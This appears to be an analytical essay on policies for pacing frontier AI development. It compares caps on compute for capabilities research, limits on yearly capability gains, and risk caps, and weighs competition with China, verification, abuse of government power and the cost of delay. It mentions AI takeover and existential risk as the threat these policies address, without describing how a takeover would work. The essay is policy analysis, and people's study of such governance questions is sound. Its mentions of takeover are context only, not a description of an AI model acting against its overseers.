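The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, would limit the computing power used for capabilities research instead of a model's performance. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record everything its chips do, publish how much of its computing power goes to each use, and let an independent auditor check the figures. The company would then keep the share used to improve capabilities below a cap. The table shows their example of a company before and after a reallocation that leaves about a fifth of its computing power for capabilities research.

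| Use of the company's computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research includes experiments, training, preparing data and running AI agents that help with any of these. It also includes safety research that makes models more capable as a side effect. Including such safety research closes a loophole, but it could also restrict useful safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too.

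Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more lasting arrangement. The estimate depends on an early start and on companies moving their computing power out of capabilities research, broadly defined. Larsen and Dean published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any of its details.

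A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share of computing from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research computing about 4.3-fold. If the company's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, research computing returns to its previous level in about 19 months (ln 4.3 ÷ ln 2.5 years). If the company's research also gets three times as much out of each unit of computing every year, the recovery takes less than nine months. The calculation leaves out human researchers, whose number the cap doesn't limit, so the true effect could be smaller.

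The calculation also shows the main weakness of capping a share, which is that research computing grows as fast as the company's total after the first cut. Better algorithms also allow more research with each unit of computing. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, the cap would have to fall from 15 per cent to 6 per cent after one year and 2.4 per cent after two to keep research computing constant. A company could also raise its research allowance by buying more chips to serve customers. The group's August proposal was much stricter. Lifland and colleagues suggested reserving 70 per cent of computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else.

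Verification would have to be precise. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) write that their basic method of disclosure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, a company that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 21 per cent. Companies have begun to disclose such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power.

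A cap on AI R&D compute would work best at the start, while a waiting period before deployment has more effect over time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the cap as similar or slightly better overall, and would ideally combine the two.

### A limit on gains within a period

A more direct approach is to limit how much capability may rise within a set period. Chan, Pachocki and colleagues list this among several conditions that governments could attach to further development. They mention it only briefly and don't say what the limit should be or how to measure it.

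Their case for preparing such tools rests on how fast automated research could become. They use *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each advance in AI adds more than enough research labour to make up for the growing difficulty of the next advance, so progress speeds up. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. They stress that the estimates are very uncertain, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration.

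If the limit were 15 index points a year, close to the normal pace, a company in the scenario with tenfold acceleration would use up its yearly allowance in about five weeks and have to hold back for the rest of the year. Anthropic might have reached such a limit already. Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index, and the company's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, a gain of 16.4 points in five months. The gain among released models was only 9.5 points.

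A limit of this kind accounts for efficiency gains, because it applies to the result however the company achieves it. It also restrains a company between the rungs of a ladder, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't. But if the limit applied per calendar year, a company could gain 15 points in December and another 15 in January, which a rolling 12-month window would prevent. A shorter window would spread the gains more evenly, but the margins of error on capability scores are large enough that a quarterly limit would often stop the wrong company.

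The limit also doesn't cap the total gain. After four years at 15 points a year, a company would be 60 points ahead of where it started, whether or not anybody had learned to control the models. Lifland and colleagues' fourth option, a cap on risk, also lets the total grow. Their example allows each company less than 1 per cent existential risk a month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 per cent (1 − 0.99^12). A government could instead combine a yearly limit on gains with a series of levels that companies may not cross before reaching a safety milestone.

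### Followers and competition with China

All these proposals slow the developers that take part, and developers outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. How long that takes depends on the leader's advantage and on how much it slows down:

time to catch up = lead ÷ (1 − leader's pace as a fraction of the follower's)

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table assumes that the follower keeps its current pace.

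| Leader's pace | With a 6-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of normal | 24 months | 48 months |
| Half of normal | 12 months | 24 months |
| A quarter of normal | 8 months | 16 months |
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |

The follower may slow down too. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies have weaker models, Chinese companies have less to distil or steal. This is probably true for followers that mostly copy, but a follower that does its own research would slow down less. The effect also depends on what a waiting period covers. If it applies only to a company's internal use, the company could release a new model and outsiders could use it for their research before its own staff were allowed to. Elifland and romeo therefore distinguish waiting periods for internal use from those that also cover customers.

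A ladder of levels lets followers inside an agreement catch up while the leader waits at one level, so most of the burden falls on the leader. Under an equal limit on yearly gains, a follower ten points behind can never catch up unless the leader gains less than its limit allows. Chan and colleagues suggest applying the strictest reporting and auditing to companies at the frontier or above a set capability. Applying a limit on gains in the same way would let followers catch up, but they would reach the frontier after fewer checks.

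Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow down and still keep its real advantage over China, which is about nine times as much computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more work, that computing power would let the country run more AI researchers, more experiments and more AI workers in the rest of the economy.

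A compute cap would reduce the American advantage in research computing from nine to one to about two to one if American companies cut the share of their computing power used for research from 64 to 15 per cent while Chinese companies stayed at 64. Parrack also considers whether China could pool its computing power while the United States could not. If four American companies each had a quarter of the American total, a pooled Chinese project would then have almost twice as much research computing as any one of them. However, the American companies would still have their chips and could move them back to research if China got too close.

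Perhaps the main disagreement is over how much extra time pacing would need to provide. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks very small, and opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A domestic limit might work if one year is enough, but on these figures it would not last long enough if ten are needed.

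### Abuse of power and the cost of delay

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to slow research at every company except a favoured one. The US government can already restrict models under its existing powers. In 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models after officials judged its capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

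A published number that applies to every company leaves officials less discretion than a case-by-case judgement of risk. Lifland and colleagues favour the cap on risk and consider it ideal if done well, but more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessments are subjective. Amodei would let the government block dangerous models through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland doubts that such a process can avoid contested judgements, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

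Using numbers doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide whether researchers have reached Pachocki's milestone, or which experiments count as capabilities research. Even a neutral rule can favour certain companies. The same percentage cap would leave a company with many chips far more computing for research than a start-up, and a young laboratory with no customers would have to leave most of its chips idle or find another use for them.

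Delay would also harm people whom better AI could help. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and Amodei, a former biologist, gives AI's benefits as one reason not to stop. Supporters of a compute cap can reply that people would get more use out of existing models, since in Larsen and Dean's example the share of computing power serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. That would help a hospital that wants more of today's AI, but not a patient whose treatment depends on a model nobody has built yet.

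Some of the delay might also be temporary. Larsen and colleagues point out that a loss limit lets companies keep improving their algorithms without using them, which could produce a sudden jump once the limit ends or somebody breaks it. If efficiency tripled each year, companies could train with nine times as much effective compute on the same chips after a two-year limit. A compute cap leaves a reserve of chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves it with unused finished models. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, because it does more harm than good only if the later jump outweighs the time gained, and because companies could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict the build-up of unused algorithms as well.
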